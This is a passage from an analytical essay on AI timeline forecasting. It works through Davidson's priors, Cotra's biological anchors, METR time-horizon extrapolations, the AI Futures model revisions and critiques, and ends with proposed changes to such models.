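Counting researchers gives a higher figure than counting years because Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for all American research. Counting computing power gives an even higher figure because chips were getting cheaper while companies spent more on them. The central combined estimate starts with a weight of 30% on each kind of trial and 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built. Davidson then uses Bayes' rule to reduce the weight of any version under which AGI was likely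 by 2020. This estimate gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

Davidson also calculated how his forecast would change if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It had not by his demanding definition, which requires a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. In the version that counts years, the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.9%. Almost all of that smaller drop comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen, and very little from the evidence of five more years of failure.

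### Does the choice of trial decide the answer?

Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% to 15% when he defines trials by computing instead of years. Switching from years to months makes no real difference, because the chance of success in the first trial shrinks to match. But the mathematics doesn't determine whether to define trials by time, people or computing. That choice requires a view of what drives AI progress.

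A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, went further and called the method useless. The reader doubted that a "first trial" for AGI means anything, let alone that it has a sensible probability connected to all later trials.

The model treats research as a series of identical lottery draws, which it certainly isn't. Taken literally, the model makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, although nobody then had most of what AGI would need. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because requiring more achievements moved probability from the early years to later ones. These versions assume only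 that at least one achievement is still missing. If we knew that several were missing, the chance could be much lower.

The tests answer the complaint about identical trials fairly well, but they don't help anyone choose between counting years and counting computing.

### Progress that the count leaves out

Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and told each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. They would not know that AI can now write software and prove new mathematical theorems.

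Ignoring progress can make the estimate badly wrong. By the summer of 1942, Fermi's team had measured a value of *k* just above 1, so they knew a large enough pile would sustain a chain reaction. Laplace's rule, applied to the three full years since the discovery of fission, would have given only a 20% chance of a reactor in the next year. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a similar point about Laplace's own example, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace calculated odds of about 1,826,251 to 1 from 5,000 years of sunrises, but anyone who knows how the solar system works has much better evidence than that count.

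Davidson acknowledges this weakness and offers his figures as a starting point. In 2021 he thought leaving out progress made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By late 2026, the same omission probably makes them too low.

Bayes' rule can combine a starting probability with evidence of progress. If the recent advances were four times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't, they would multiply the odds of AGI in that period by four. Someone who started at 12%, from Laplace's rule, should then move to about 36%, and someone who started at 2.6%, from Davidson's calendar-year version, should move to about 10%. The factor of four is invented, and estimating the real one requires a model of how current progress leads to AGI.

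## How timeline models for transformative AI should change

Four published models use current progress to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. They start from different inputs: the computation a brain performs, the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up AI research, and a list of everything that would have to go right.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated when someone could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI system.

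Cotra began by estimating how much computation the training would take using the algorithms of 2020. Her central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 10²⁴ calculations. Repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹. She gave those two extremes weights of 5% and 10% and put most of the rest on figures in between, many of which depend on how much data a brain-sized neural network would need.

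She then made three assumptions about the future:

- Better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

In this model, transformative AI becomes possible once the computation a developer can afford exceeds the computation required. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. She wrote that the change came mostly from further thought and discussion rather than from events.

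Her assumption about algorithms turned out to be the most wrong. The one measurement available in 2020, for image recognition, gave a halving time of 16 months, and Cotra chose a slower pace than that. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, later put the halving time at about eight months. Suppose the affordable computation was ten billion times too small in 2025. That gap is invented, but with Cotra's assumptions about price and spending, the date depends on the algorithms like this:

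| Algorithms halve the requirement every | Total doublings per year | Gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.3 | 2050 |
| 16 months | 1.65 | 2045 |
| 8 months | 2.4 | 2039 |

Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from, and in this example, using its figure unchanged would still have given a date six years too late. Some critics nevertheless suspect that social pressure kept her date late enough to seem respectable, and that she would have adjusted another input if her figure for algorithmic progress had been right. Her 2022 revision did change several other assumptions, so an earlier date had been possible.

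### METR's time horizon

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI's abilities don't have to guess how much computation intelligence needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the best-known trend works. METR hires skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

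The best systems' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point and a target. Suppose AI can do 8-hour tasks and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The target is 21 times as long, so reaching it takes about 4.4 doublings (log₂ 21). That is 18 months if each doubling takes four months and 31 months if each takes seven.

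METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours from its older set of tasks unreliable, so a recent starting point is hard to find. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | 167-hour tasks arrive |
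|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 129 days | 3.8 | June 2027 |
| 12 hours | 7 months | 3.8 | April 2028 |
| 5.3 hours | 129 days | 5.0 | November 2027 |
| 66 hours | 129 days | 1.3 | July 2026 |

These dates are for systems that succeed half the time. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 could do tasks of only about 70 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 7.2 doublings, which moves the date from June 2027 to August 2028.

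For even higher reliability, we can use the shape of the curve. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *L* is

1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls. An *H* of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes give a *k* of about 0.6. The 99% horizon is then only about 19 seconds, and a month-long task at 99% success would be 15 doublings away, in May 2031. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, so this date shows only how much the reliability requirement matters.

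Forecasts based on this trend have mostly underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. That was already longer than the seven-month trend implied, but by March she thought it was much too conservative. Most of the forecasters Todd scored also underestimated the 80% horizon, which reached three hours in April.

The measurements have serious weaknesses for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks that long illegitimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons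 too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 129 days, an error that large would move the forecast date by about five months.

Equal multiples of task length also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Some of the growth in the horizon may therefore have come from a range of task lengths where increases were easier.

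The most damaging criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from other benchmark scores put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI, or about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon at Google.

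Those ratios exaggerate the problem with METR's own trend. A trend that starts at three hours in April and doubles every 129 days reaches about six hours in September, roughly 30 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the jobs staff give to AI can't be done as described, no system could reach 80% on them. But even a thirtyfold gap is nearly five doublings, or about 21 months, so a forecast for real work needs a later date than one for METR's tasks.

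### AI 2027 and its revisions

The model behind *AI 2027* started from the same trend and added two kinds of acceleration. In the model, each doubling of METR's time horizon might take less time than the one before, and AI would speed up the research that improves AI. These accelerations let the scenario go from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 129/0.1, or 1,290 days. The formula therefore gives an unlimited time horizon after about three and a half years, whatever the initial horizon.

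The writers replaced this model in December 2025 with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved that median to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change, which was based on judgement rather than measurement, removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

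By August they had doubts about using METR's trend at all, since nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would amount to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an automated coder at 20, and a doubling time of five months for the part of uplift above 1. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters did not:

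| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built a model together gave 90%-confidence dates that differed by 40 years. They estimated that real progress had been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from their earlier estimates.

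METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main calculation behind the estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

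If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of this speedup by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They now gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Several simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Rerunning the old model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's 1.7 gave a median of February 2027.

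This was a large revision to base on one report. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its effect would be only about 1.3. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Including its unreleased models strengthens the case for continuing acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

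The new extrapolations are also less independent than they look, because several rely on data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model's predictions had been so far off. Until they can, the model's February 2027 date deserves much less trust than the direction of the change.

### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached a very different answer in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, already deployed at scale. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened:

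| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
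| Depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

The usual objection to this method is that the steps are correlated. Suppose a project has ten steps and each has a 60% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). But suppose the project is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance at every step, or hard, with a 25% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance on its own, but the chance that all ten succeed is now 30%, because success at one step is strong evidence that the project is easy. The second step's chance rises to 80% once the first has succeeded, and the third step's chance rises to 90% once the first two have succeeded.

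Multiplying many probabilities also magnifies small errors. If all ten estimates are a tenth too low, their product is about a third of the correct value. People rarely assign 98% to a step they have described as uncertain, so listing more steps tends to lower the final estimate.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection, and admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that each figure assumes success at the earlier steps. For example, they expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation. That is a fair answer for the derailments but a less convincing one for the technical steps. AI that had passed the first two could help with the next three, but they doubted that it would speed up hardware much.

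The correlation objection shows that the 0.4% is fragile, but doesn't supply a better number. Raising the probability of every step by a tenth only brings the total to about 1.1%. The step on running cost matters more than any other, and it rests on an estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. The forecast runs until 2043, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI before then. Recent progress therefore doesn't refute their forecast, though it makes their first two steps look more likely than they did in 2023.

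### Slow diffusion and faster research

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. Better methods don't remove these delays, and high benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI will be in a real job.

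METR's assessment challenges this view most directly for AI research. An AI company can use its own models as soon as they are ready and needs no licence to run experiments, so most of the usual delays don't apply. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

But some of METR's other evidence from the same month supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that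 the models fell short on open-ended work. If choosing what to research depends on the same kind of judgement, AI could speed up the rest of the research process without automating all of it.

The disagreement matters less when a definition of transformative AI requires adoption as well as capability. Two of Karnofsky's three tests concern only capability, so faster AI research means they would be met sooner. A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution also requires adoption. If such a transition needs 10 more years of research at the old pace and then 20 years of adoption, doubling the speed of research only reduces the total from 30 years to 25.

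Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about most of the economy over the next few years, even if METR is right about Anthropic. After that, much more capable AI might also speed up adoption, perhaps by doing whole jobs without anyone having to reorganise a workplace around it, but we can't tell from METR's assessment or the history of electricity whether it would.

### Changes to the models

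Each model should give separate dates for capability, dependable use and economic effect. For this, the METR extrapolation needs several thresholds instead of one. With the figures above, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% success in June 2027 and 80% success in August 2028. Estimating the date of any economic effect requires adding an adoption time to the later date. The ten-step chain can also give a separate capability estimate. Multiplying the probabilities of its two software steps and of avoiding its five derailments gives about 9%, and including the requirements for low cost, robots and mass production reduces that to 0.4%.

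Dates should also depend explicitly on compute and money, as they did in the fusion plan of 1976. In the biological anchors model, forecasters should change the spending curve. With algorithms halving the compute requirement every eight months, the invented gap closed in 2039. If spending stopped growing in 2025, it would close in 2042. But less money would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for their experiments. If the halving time also rose to 16 months, the gap would close in 2054.

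The AI Futures forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so anyone using them as ordinary forecasts has to multiply them by the probability that no such slowdown occurs. For example, a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 becomes 42% if there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules it out. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) shows how to put such conditions into the question. It asked 18 forecasters how likely AI progress is to more than triple in speed if AI matches top human researchers by 2027.

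Timeline models need a range of doubling times so that their margin of error grows with the horizon. With METR's interval of 104 to 158 days, the forecast for month-long tasks runs from March to September 2027, about six months. For year-long tasks of 2,000 hours, it runs from March 2028 to April 2029, or 13 months. Farmer and Lafond's formula adds further error for future shocks to the trend. In the biological anchors model, the range of two to three years for algorithms should have been much wider, since it rested on one study of a different kind of AI.

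Timeline models should correct estimates from interested parties for their measured bias. The uplift figure in the AI Futures model is the obvious one to correct. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 4 instead of Kokotajlo's 2 moves the forecast for the automated coder from May 2028 to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 moves it to May 2029. A steady exaggeration distorts the estimated growth rate less than it distorts the starting level, so self-reports are safer for estimating the growth rate.

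The correction can also make the date earlier. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The factor mattered because Anthropic has a warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. A company may understate its progress where a high figure would bring new obligations, even if it overstates that progress to investors.

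Finally, models need a chance of acceleration as well as a chance of stalling. The ten-step chain has five ways for progress to be derailed and no step for AI speeding up the others, while the simplest METR extrapolation assumes a constant pace. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but could not pin down the new growth rate. For year-long tasks at 50% success, three possible paths from February 2026 give these dates:

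| Path | Year-long tasks arrive |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | January 2028 |
| Doublings stay at 129 days | September 2028 |
| Doublings return to seven months | May 2030 |

Here the faster path brings the date forward by eight months, while the slower one delays it by 20 months. A forecaster who gives both paths equal weight should therefore keep the median near September 2028 but make the tail of late dates longer than the tail of early ones.
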